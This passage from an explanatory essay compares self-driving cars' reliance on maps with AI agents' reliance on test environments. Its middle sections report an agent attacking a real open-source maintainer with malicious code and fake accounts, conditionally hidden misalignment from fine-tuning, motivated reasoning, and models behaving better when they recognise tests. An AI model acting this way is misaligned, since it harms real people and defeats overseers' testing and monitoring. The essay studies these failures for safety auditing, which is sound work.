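If the effects of a moved camera and noisy pictures were independent, OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds 59.7% of the time with the first and 76.7% with the second, should succeed about 47% of the time with both. In paired tests, which used slightly different changes, Fei and colleagues found that success rates were consistently lower than independence predicts. So a developer who tests each change separately will overestimate how well the arm copes with a real kitchen.

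Newer models cope far better. A model described in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded on 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, with no extra training for the changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% for its model. The best existing model that Fei and colleagues had tested a year earlier scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the ΔWAM model succeeded 96.2% of the time, while none of the 2025 models had reached 50%. It still failed about seven times as often on changed tasks as on the original ones, and according to the paper, its method doesn't solve the problems caused by moved cameras or large rearrangements.

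More varied training is one remedy. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a different starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. As with the driving networks trained on damaged maps, the training helped much more with some problems than with others.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

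A language model's training can also leave it safe in one setting and unsafe in another. Developers have taught and tested refusal mostly in conversation. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching a database or sending a payment. Researchers noticed early on that refusals learned in chat carry over poorly to actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that ran a forbidden database query while replying that it had to follow data protection rules.

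Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models, all small or fairly old by current standards. They took harmful requests that each model had refused in chat and gave it matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of these matching requests led to an unsafe action.

The lowest figure is low because that model rarely acted. It used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe.

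Adding safety reminders to the agent's standing instructions reduced the problem in every model. In one model, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe actions fell from 25% to 3%, and in another it fell from 63% to 39%. The reminder is part of the agent's prepared surroundings, as a map is for a self-driving car. If a company deployed the first model with the reminder and later shortened the instructions to save money, it could remove most of the protection without changing the model.

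### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

Models can also behave well in almost every conversation and badly in a few that resemble something in their training. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, can cause this. If the examples show one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, the model may give harmful or malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

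Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three remedies that developers have proposed and found that each can hide misalignment without removing it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes all contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. It gave none to a user bored on a road trip, for example, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

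A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the model was instructed to format its answers like code, 25% were misaligned. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code, the figure was still 22.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained the model on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, which is the order a company would probably use for a repair. The model could then pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work covers Anthropic's production training, as finding the same pattern in a model after safety training with human feedback. Chat training seems to repair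 behaviour in conversations like those it contains, but to leave more of the problem in settings it doesn't cover.

These were small experiments with deliberately bad data, and the remedies often lowered the rate of bad answers even when the cue was present. Unlike a car that has memorized a street and drives better there than elsewhere, the fine-tuned model behaved worse in familiar surroundings. Testing in new settings exposes the car's reliance on memory but could miss the model's fault completely.

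### A test that reached the real internet

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI tests under permissive conditions to find out what models can do, so it had left internet access on and switched off some safety filters.

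On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff detected unusual data leaving the research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

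A closed network is an environmental support because it lets a model attempt anything without hurting anybody. When UK AISI opened the network and switched off the filters, it in effect measured R0, the risk without those supports, although it hadn't meant to do so on real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) now argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

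In its reasoning during the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a "persona", as if the person were a character in the exercise. This suggested a fairly comforting explanation, that the model attacked only because it thought its surroundings were fictional, much as a car with an old map drives into a closed lane that the map shows as open. In August, AISI didn't yet know how far this was true, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

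### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI, October 2026).

On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, so that the record doesn't outgrow what the model can process. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays for each number of clarifications tested. They also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

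Once Mythos 5 had about four of the 16 clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay.

The earlier traffic cone arithmetic shows how odd this is. If each clarification is three times as likely to appear when the maintainer is real (an invented figure), and the clarifications are independent, then four of them multiply the odds that the maintainer is real by 3⁴, or 81, and sixteen multiply the odds by 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. Mythos 5 answered as if it had a strong prior that evidence could overturn, but it acted as if it had a hard prior, or as if its actions didn't depend on the question at all.

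The second possibility looks more likely. In many of the runs where models attacked, their reasoning never considered harm to real people. An instruction also prevented most attacks, which facts had failed to do. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays, down from all 25. That is still a lot for an explicit prohibition, and with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

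So models can also misbehave when they do not take a setting to be artificial. The Waymo car in San Antonio, which detected the floodwater and drove into it, is a closer parallel than the old map. Both systems had the relevant information but did not use it properly in their decisions.

The evidence is limited because the replays took place in a simulator, so Mythos 5 might have been right to disbelieve some of the clarifications. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite saying yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

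### Reasons that all point the same way

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave unsound reasons for thinking the situation was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though real programmers commonly have such files. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, which was the actual year. Occasionally it treated agreement between separate websites about dates as proof of a careful fake, although real websites would be expected to agree.

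Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably isn't the cause. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they had no access to the details of that training. In an assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

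Mythos 5's mistakes consistently favoured continuing. Errors in an outdated map have no such bias, since a crew can move a lane left or right. More evidence is a good remedy for an outdated map, but a weaker one for reasoning that can turn almost any evidence into support for the same plan.

This also makes the behaviour harder to catch. Some companies use software to read a model's reasoning and flag signs of harmful intent. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as harmless.

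### Eight models in a hundred simulated exercises

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to test whether the behaviour was limited to one model. In each exercise, a model that had failed at its assigned task could attack an outsider instead. Software simulated the internet, so nobody was at risk. They also recorded the main reason each model gave when it stopped short of an attack.

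| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | not allowed, or harmful |
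| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not allowed, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of practical obstacles. In one Mythos 5 run, such obstacles included a blocked email connection and a CAPTCHA. GPT-5.5's zero depended on obstacles that nobody had put there to make it safe. The rate could rise in a setting with fewer obstacles, or with a more capable model that can get past them. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it ran out of room for its long reasoning in about three quarters of its runs.

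A low rate in these exercises doesn't carry over to every situation either. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never got as far as delivering an attack here, but both often continued Mythos 5's half-finished attack from July when it was replayed to them. The two measures differ, since the replay also counted preparations as continuing. Even so, a model may be much less likely to start an attack than to continue one recorded as the plan in its own notes.

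### When the model recognizes the test

Testers have to distinguish a model's suspicion that the people and websites it encounters are simulated from its suspicion that somebody is checking its conduct. A model that attacks because it suspects a simulation might not attack in real life, so testers could overestimate the danger. They could underestimate it if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being checked, since it might behave worse in real life.

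The first suspicion was common in GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning included statements in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The results were in fact fabricated, which makes the model's 32% figure hard to interpret, although AISI notes that the attacks were still outside its assigned task. For the other seven models, statements that the internet services were real outnumbered statements that they were simulated, which is further evidence that models can misbehave without believing the setting is simulated.

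A model that says it is in a simulation may not be in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that such statements appeared 0.76% of the time in the company's real internal use. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has said that nothing is real.

The second suspicion applies to the models in the table that attacked least. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects the limits it has been given. Anthropic's later models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less. They may have become safer, better at recognizing the test, or both.

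A calculation shows how much this matters. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and all of them informative, one could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, by the same reasoning as for Waymo's serious crashes in Atlanta. The general rule is

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of runs

Suppose the model recognized the test in 90% of the runs (an invented figure) and always behaves well when it does. Only 30 runs would then show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, so even with a score of zero, the limit rises to about 10%.

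Even in those 30 runs, a model may have recognized the test without mentioning it. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise had been for, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of alignment, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

UK AISI had the same problem in earlier tests. Two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated.

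If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, then the test is its environmental support. Testers measure R1, the risk when the model detects a test, but the public is exposed to R0, the risk when it doesn't. Tesla's and Wayve's supervised driving also hides R0, but there the human driver lowers the risk by taking the wheel, whereas in a recognized test the model lowers it by changing its own behavior.

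### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

An HD map is a known input that an engineer can remove or alter. Some of the safeguards around a language model are just as easy to remove. For example, testers can switch off a filter, delete a safety reminder or open a closed network, preferably in simulation.

A cue that a model picks up in training can't be deleted the way a map can, and it can be hard to test for. Dubiński and colleagues could look for a fish-related fault because they had put the poisoned fish recipes into the training data themselves. A developer who hasn't noticed a few hundred bad examples in the data doesn't know whether to test with fish, computer code or something else.

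Driving networks that memorize streets are a better comparison for language models than cars with HD maps, because they have the same problem. But a researcher who suspects that a network has memorized a street knows which streets were in its training data and what a changed one would look like. Testing for memorization is even easier with robot arms, because a table holds a limited number of objects to move. There is no comparable list of the situations in which people use a language model.

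Even "no support" is hard to define for a language model. A car's task on a street is the same with or without a map. But every prompt has some wording, format and apparent purpose, so a tester can replace one set of cues with another but can't remove them all. R0 for a map is therefore one number on a given set of streets, while R0 for an unknown cue depends on what the tester replaces it with.

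An AI model may recognize that it is being tested, which has no real equivalent in driving. A car may do better on a test track because it has memorized the track, and researchers can correct for that by using a new one. But a new test alone won't correct for a model that recognizes tests in general. More realistic tests will help, though a more capable model may be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use.

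## How can a hidden dependence be found before deployment?

A developer can remove the HD map from a self-driving car and see how the car behaves without it, so the map is a good place to start an audit. The aim is to make each support fail deliberately, where nobody can get hurt, before a road crew or a power cut makes it fail on a public street.

### Breaking each support in four ways

The audit starts with a list of everything outside the car that its safety might depend on. The map, the route and the remote staff are obvious entries. People easily forget supports that have never failed, such as the mobile network, so it helps to list what each supplier and input provides.

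The developer then tests the car with each support removed, degraded, out of date and contradicting the sensors.

| Support | Removed | Degraded | Out of date | Contradicting the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD map | No map | Some lane lines missing | Last year's map of a rebuilt street | Map of a different street |
| Navigation route | No route | Long gaps between route points | Route enters a street that has become one-way | Route point inside a parked lorry |
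| Remote assistance | No connection | Answers arrive ten minutes late | Advice based on an old camera picture | Advice to proceed with a pedestrian in front |

An out-of-date map is right about nearly everything, so its errors can be harder to reject than those of an absurd map. There is a hint of this in the results for the network that Monninger and colleagues tested, which scored lower with the map of another recorded street (17.8) than with the map of a random spot, possibly nowhere near a road (20.1). A developer who tests only with absurd maps will probably underestimate Rw, the risk with a wrong map.

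A system can also learn to recognize faults that software creates. Lambert and Hays trained networks to judge whether a map still matched the street, using maps that their software had altered. One network received only the map, without a camera image of the street. It was right 84% of the time on artificial changes, as often as a network that received both, but only 54% of the time on real changes, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognize the software's alterations. A car could pass a fault test in the same way, so the tests should include genuine old maps, which any company that updates its maps can keep.

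### Did the car notice?

For every test, the developer records whether the car's behaviour became unsafe and whether the system noticed the fault.

| | The system noticed | The system did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour stayed safe** | It handled the fault | It was robust, or lucky |
| **Behaviour became unsafe** | It responded badly | Silent failure |

A silent failure is the worst kind because nothing triggers a fallback. The car doesn't slow down, no request reaches the remote staff, and the log may look normal, so the developer may learn of the problem only from a crash. The Waymo car that hit the pole in Phoenix failed silently, whereas the one that drove into the San Antonio flood had detected the water but responded badly.

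A driving model can detect a hazard and still respond badly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined the driving model DiffusionDrive in simulated crash tests, where another road user gets in the car's way. In 95.9% of the collisions, the model had detected the other road user beforehand. The figure for a second model, SparseDrive, was almost the same. Using stricter or looser definitions of detection changed the figures by a few percentage points. The models detected threats from the side most reliably, yet collided in half of those tests. A developer that recorded only collisions might spend a year improving perception when the fault was mostly in the planning.

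A test should count a fault as noticed only if the warning comes early enough to act on. *Dual Stress* (2026) ran a navigation program through 2,000 simulated scenarios with two kinds of alarm, one based on distances to obstacles and the other on a "stress" signal from the planner. Braking could in principle have prevented 309 of the 316 collisions. In 78 cases an alarm sounded, but too late, typically by 0.05 seconds. A test that checked only whether an alarm sounded would have counted all 78 as noticed. The developer therefore has to set a deadline for each fault before the tests begin, based on how long the car needs to stop or a person needs to take over.

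Results in the "robust, or lucky" cell also need checking. A car might stay in its lane without a map only because the street was straight. The developer should repeat such a test where losing the support ought to matter, such as at a junction with confusing road markings.

### Supports that nobody put on the list

These tests can't reveal a dependence the developer doesn't know about, such as a network's memory of particular streets. A paired test like the one Poh and colleagues ran can reveal this kind of dependence. The developer trains one copy of a model with drives through a certain district and another copy without them, then compares their scores on scenes that neither copy has seen.

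To allow for any general advantage, the developer subtracts A's lead in places that neither has visited:

effect of exposure = (A − B where only A has visited) − (A − B where neither has visited)

For DiffusionDrive, this is 6.9 − 0.7, or about 6.2 points. Poh and colleagues needed no new driving for the test because they had split the same recordings in two ways and could pick out the scenes that neither split used for training.

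Their check on the training is worth repeating. The two copies of DiffusionDrive scored about the same on their own training scenes, 93.8 and 93.3, so neither had learned those scenes less well. On scenes that only the first copy had trained on, it led by about 7 points, hardly more than the 6.9 it gained from *other* drives through the same place. So removing the exact test recordings from the training data, as every careful developer does, leaves nearly all of this advantage intact.

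The drawback is that each comparison needs at least one more full training run. The developer also has to choose what to leave out of the training data. A paired test on one district gives little evidence of whether the network has memorized another, but testing a few districts chosen at random would give a fair estimate for the whole service area.

A replacement test is cheaper. The developer swaps a live input for stored information, as Löwens and colleagues did when they gave a driving model memories of a place instead of camera pictures. A third run, with neither, is essential for reading the result:

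share replaced = (score with stored input − score with neither) / (score with live input − score with neither)

This share is 18.2 / 20.8, or about 88%, on the NAVSIM benchmark and about 47% on the closed-loop Bench2Drive. A high share shows that the benchmark gives nearly full marks for driving from memory, and a developer should know this before using the benchmark for the rest of the audit. The same swap works for other inputs. For instance, feeding the car a frozen radar picture would show whether any test in the collection requires working radar.

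### Dangers that need several conditions at once

Waymo's report on the Phoenix pole listed four conditions that all had to hold before a collision could happen. Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 combinations. If only the combination where all four hold is dangerous, a developer who tests a normal street with none of the conditions, and then each condition on its own, would run five tests and the car would pass them all.

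Five better-chosen tests can do more. In this table, 0 means a condition is normal and 1 means it has changed, so 1100 means only the first two conditions have changed.

| Method | Tests | Finds a danger that needs the first two conditions | Finds a danger that needs all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | No | No |
| Every pair covered | 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | Yes | No |
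| Every combination | All 16 | Yes | Yes |

The plan in the middle row takes no more test runs than the top one and includes every possible setting of every pair of conditions, yet it still misses the Phoenix fault. Running every combination is easy with four conditions, but 20 conditions have more than a million combinations. The developer then has to cover all the pairs, perhaps all the groups of three, and run every combination only for conditions that engineers can see a way to interact. For the pole, those would be all the conditions that could keep the car away from a solid object: the map's road edge, the damage score and any neighbouring obstacle.

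When a test changes several things at once, one change can keep the car from encountering another. If the developer removes the map and the car immediately pulls over, it never reaches the pole, so the test doesn't show how it handles poles. The developer needs to record whether the car reached the hazard.

If the developer doesn't test a dangerous combination of conditions before deployment, a large fleet will still encounter it on the road. If each of four conditions holds on one pull-over in ten, independently of the others, all four hold on one in 10,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 pull-overs a day would encounter that combination about once a day.

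### One cause, several failures

That calculation assumed that supports fail independently, but often they don't. Suppose the mobile network and the traffic lights are each out of action for one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are out at the same time for one hour in a million. If a power cut takes out both for one hour in 10,000, they are out together 100 times as often, even though each is still out for only one hour in 1,000.

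So the developer needs a list of what could make the supports fail, as well as a list of the supports themselves. For each cause, the developer works out every support it could disable, then tests the system with all of them disabled at once.

| Cause | Traffic lights | Mobile network | Remote staff | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Dark | May fail | Too many requests | Updates may stop |
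| Fault in the company's central computers | Normal | Normal | Out of reach | Updates stop |
| Bad map release | Normal | Normal | Too many requests | Wrong for every car |

The "too many requests" entries appear only when many cars are in trouble at the same time, so these tests need a simulated fleet. San Francisco's blackout is the obvious first case to simulate.

A single error can also disable both a system and its safeguard, as when a planner and the program that checks its plans read the same wrong map. In the audit, the developer should corrupt the map that both programs read, because corrupting only the planner's copy would make the checker look more reliable than it is.

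### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the car passes every test in a set of 300. By the rule already applied to Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and nothing stronger. The rule follows from the chance of n clean results in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the tests are independent and each has a chance p of failure. The limit is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

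(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. If a fleet meets 100 changed streets a day, 300 tests on changed streets without a failure would still be consistent with about one failure a day. To show that the fleet will fail less than once a year, or once in 36,500 encounters, the developer would need about 110,000 tests without a failure.

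One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If one of 300 tests fails and the developer fixes the fault, the fix changes the software, so the other 299 results belong to an older version. Strictly speaking, the developer has to rerun those 299 tests as well as the failed one before claiming 300 clean results.

The tests also have to be independent, and driving tests rarely are. Ten runs through the same junction on the same afternoon share its paint, its light and most of its traffic. Poh and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated their error margins, by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes. A common rule of thumb for the number of independent tests that a grouped set is worth is

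n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With 300 tests in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the set is worth about 55 independent tests. The limit then rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Three hundred different streets would be much better evidence than thirty streets tested ten times each.

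### What closed-loop simulation adds

Software can generate 110,000 rebuilt streets, more than anyone could stage physically. A recording of a real drive isn't enough, because the traffic in it can't respond to the car being tested. Waymo compares using one to "stepping into a video replay".

A closed-loop simulator runs in a cycle, as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes for the chip company's simulator. The driving model chooses its steering and braking, and one program moves the car and the other road users accordingly. A second program, called a world model, generates the camera pictures the car would now receive, and the driving model uses them for its next decision. An early mistake can therefore grow. If the car drifts towards an old lane, it gets pictures from that worse position, and the test shows whether it recovers.

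The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, generates both camera images and lidar measurements. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. This lets it generate events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac. Engineers can change how the Waymo car drives, to find out what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also change the road layout, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe changes in words, such as a different time of day or snow.

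Control over the layout is especially useful for this audit. An engineer could leave the car's stored map unchanged, move the lanes in the generated street by two metres, and run the test in dry weather, in rain and with a bus in the next lane. This would measure Rw for the rebuilt street without putting anyone on it. Waymo's announcement mentions altered road layouts but doesn't describe such a test.

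A simulator can make a test too hard or too easy. If it draws a kerb badly, the car may fail a test that it would pass on a real street, which wastes engineers' time. A test that is too easy is a more serious problem. When a crew grinds off old paint, for example, it often leaves faint dark strips, which are visible in one of the Lambert and Hays examples. If a world model draws a clean road surface instead, it removes a misleading cue that the car will meet in reality.

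A simulator's errors also depend on how it generates scenes. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from a recorded drive produce distorted images when the car goes too far from the recorded route, because there is no footage from there. Waymo says that its world model keeps the images realistic in such cases, but the model has to generate what the cameras didn't record, so the simulated street may look realistic but differ from the actual one. Quality is also harder to keep stable in long simulations, and Waymo has built a more efficient version of the model for them. Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how closely the car's simulated failures match its real ones.

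The 3/n rule doesn't account for conditions missing from the simulator. After 110,000 simulated tests without a failure, it puts the upper limit on the failure rate in simulation at about 0.003%. If one real street in 1,000 has a feature that makes the car fail and that the simulator never generates, the true failure rate is at least 0.1%, nearly 40 times that limit.

One way to check a simulator is to rebuild known incidents in it. Waymo could run its April 2026 software in a simulated copy of the closed Phoenix freeway ramps. That software is known to have driven past the signs, so if the simulated car stops for them, something is wrong with the simulation. The AI system that judges the driving needs a similar check. Waymo uses this system, called the Critic, to pick out bad driving in simulation and on the road, so that the driving system isn't "grading its own homework". If the Critic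 overlooks the same hazard as the driving system, a silent failure is recorded as a pass. Showing the Critic real crashes would give at least a rough measure of how much it misses.

### Detecting changed roads in service

No audit will find everything, so the car also needs to detect trouble while driving. For a car with an HD map, the most direct method is to compare the map with the street.

In 2021, Lambert and Hays made the first public attempt to measure how well networks detect real changes that leave a map out of date. Their best design drew the map as it would look from the car's front camera and gave a network both the drawing and the camera picture. Its average accuracy was 84% on artificial changes and 72% on real ones. It caught 67% of the real changes that were visible to the camera and wrongly reported a change in 22% of the unchanged views. A version trained with some of its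 inputs randomly blanked out caught 72% of the changes but raised false alarms in 26% of the unchanged views. Lambert and Hays considered the networks not yet accurate enough for use in a car.

False alarms would far outnumber correct ones because the chance of meeting a changed part of the map at any given moment is only about 1 in 18,000. With a 67% detection rate and a 22% false alarm rate, a network would be right in about 1 alarm in 6,000. A car that stopped for every alarm would hardly move, so the software would have to ignore nearly all of them.

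Pooling reports from several cars helps. If the company acts only when at least three of five passing cars report a change, and the cars' errors are independent, it catches about 80% of the changes and false alarms fall to about 7%. The errors won't be fully independent, because low sun or a worn crossing can cause the same error in every car. The first cars through the rebuilt street also don't benefit from pooling, so there is good reason to keep testing how cars behave with the old map.

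Newer work has improved on this. *RTMap* (2025) describes a network that compares the stored map with the road, works out the car's position and updates the map, all at once. On a test of added and removed pedestrian crossings from the same dataset, it caught 48.9% of the changes and was right about 66.0% of the unchanged cases, while the older method scored 40.0% and 68.2%. The older method did much better in the original study, so this test was presumably harder, which would explain why 48.9% is lower than the earlier 67%. But the new network still missed about half of the changes, which is a poor result for a safeguard.

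All these figures concern permanent changes to lanes and crossings. Lambert and Hays left out road works because they thought the car's ordinary object detection should handle cones and barriers. Waymo's construction-zone recall shows that this can also fail, so even a perfect map-change detector would leave a gap at road works.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car without a stored map has nothing to compare with the street, but it can still look for signs that it is out of its depth. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide such monitors into three kinds according to what they check:

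- whether the current conditions are within the operational design domain;
- whether the input resembles the training data;
- whether the model's internal activity or output looks like that of a model making an error.

Their example is a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. For the simplest check, they wrote down the distances and angles at which the system was meant to work. Only 64% of the pictures in a standard training set fell within those limits, and they removed the rest before training.

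The rebuilt street would probably pass the first two checks, because it meets the listed conditions and looks like thousands of training pictures. Only a monitor that checks for errors in the model's own behaviour has much chance of catching the problem, and such monitors are hard to build.

Unfamiliarity is a weak guide to failure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors on VAD, an end-to-end driving model. It counted a moment as a failure if the planned path was more than 2 metres from the human driver's on average, or caused a collision that the human had avoided. A monitor that measured how unusual the model's bird's-eye view of the street was scored 0.526, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor trained on examples of good and bad plans did far better. But for some definitions of failure, the planned path and the car's own motion predicted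 failure better than anything inside the network. When the failure was a wrong heading, the command to turn or go straight scored 0.795 by itself. Wrong headings are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can learn the shortcut of detecting turns and still get a good score.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for one silent failure, a detector overlooking a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal description of a picture with that of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and rejects the picture if the two are inconsistent. They set it to reject 5% of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a large set of ordinary photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. Three monitors that reject unfamiliar pictures raised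 the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%.

The researchers then kept the same setting and changed the kind of picture. Across six categories, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the detector found an average of only 34.2% of the people in the pictures that the monitor accepted. The figure for bad weather, which is more relevant to cars, was 71.4%. The monitor was therefore weaker in conditions where a driver would most want it to work. In pictures of rain, snow or fog that it had passed as safe, the detector missed more than a quarter of the people.

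Different monitors catch different failures. In *Dual Stress*, the stress alarm gave a timely warning of 85 collisions that all the distance alarms missed, and the distance alarms caught 18 that the stress alarm missed. Running both would prevent more collisions but cause more false alarms, and the study didn't measure that trade-off at an equal rate of false alarms. Dario and colleagues recommend reporting the share of dangerous cases a monitor stops, the share it lets through and the share of safe cases it rejects.

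### What the audit can do for language-model agents

Much of this also applies to a language model that acts through tools. Its developer can list the safety reminders, filters, approval steps and network restrictions around it, then break each one in simulation. A reminder can be missing, be cut short by a summary, refer to tools the agent no longer has, or contradict a web page the agent has just read. UK AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident were partly a test of this last kind, since they added facts that contradicted the model's apparent assumptions.

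Agents are in some ways easier to test than cars. A developer can restart one from the same point hundreds of times, with a single sentence changed. Developers can also test combinations of features. Ten yes-or-no features of a task give 1,024 combinations, and running each one 300 times would take about 307,000 runs, which is a lot of computing but requires no road testing. *OGAM* (2026) did a similar test with four robot-arm models, all of which succeeded with ten standard instructions. When only the wording changed, with the same task, scene and starting position, some of the models failed, and some coped much better than others.

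*OGAM* also monitors the robot during the task, by comparing the object the network attends to with the one it attended to in a successful run. The monitor stopped 87% to 100% of the failing runs and 3% to 5% of the successful ones, though the paper warns that these are observed rates and not guaranteed limits. In most of the failing runs it didn't stop, the network attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. Software that monitors a language model by reading its reasoning can similarly miss an attack that the reasoning presents as harmless.

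The two-by-two table is harder to fill in for an agent. When Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person and carried on, the result clearly belonged under "responded badly". But if a model's output doesn't mention the problem, the tester can't tell whether the model noticed it.

In principle, a developer who suspects a batch of training data can train one copy of the model with it and one without. This is expensive for a large model, so the developer might instead compare smaller models, or copies that differ only in their final stage of training, and hope that the result carries over. Even then, the comparison reveals a difference only if the test prompts happen to contain the cue that triggers it.

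The 3/n limit has the same weakness. It applies only to situations like those tested, and only if the model behaves as it would in real use, which a model that recognizes tests may not do. Users will also give an agent tasks that no tester thought of. After 300 clean runs of a simulated payment task, a developer can say that the agent probably misuses payments in fewer than 1% of similar tasks with the same instructions and tools. The developer would need to test again after adding even one tool.

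## When is it reasonable to keep relying on prepared surroundings?

After an audit shows that a car needs its map, the company still has to decide whether to remove that dependence or accept it. Accepting it can be reasonable, because many of the safest machines depend entirely on their surroundings. A lift, for example, can only travel in the shaft built for it.

### Lifts, trains and landing beams

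A lift runs in a closed shaft, and electrical contacts keep it from moving while a landing door is open. If it descends too fast, a governor triggers clamps that grip the guide rails.

Many railways divide the track into sections and run a weak current through the rails of each one. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, and the signal guarding that section turns red. A broken wire also stops the current and turns the signal red, so this fault delays trains without endangering them.

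An airliner landing in fog can follow two radio beams from the ground, one marking the centre line of the runway and the other the angle of descent. Monitors on the ground check the beams and switch them off within seconds if they drift. The cockpit instruments then show a warning, and the crew normally climbs away to try again. Switching off a bad beam means the crew faces R0, the risk with no support, instead of Rw, the risk with wrong support. R0 is low as long as the plane can still climb.

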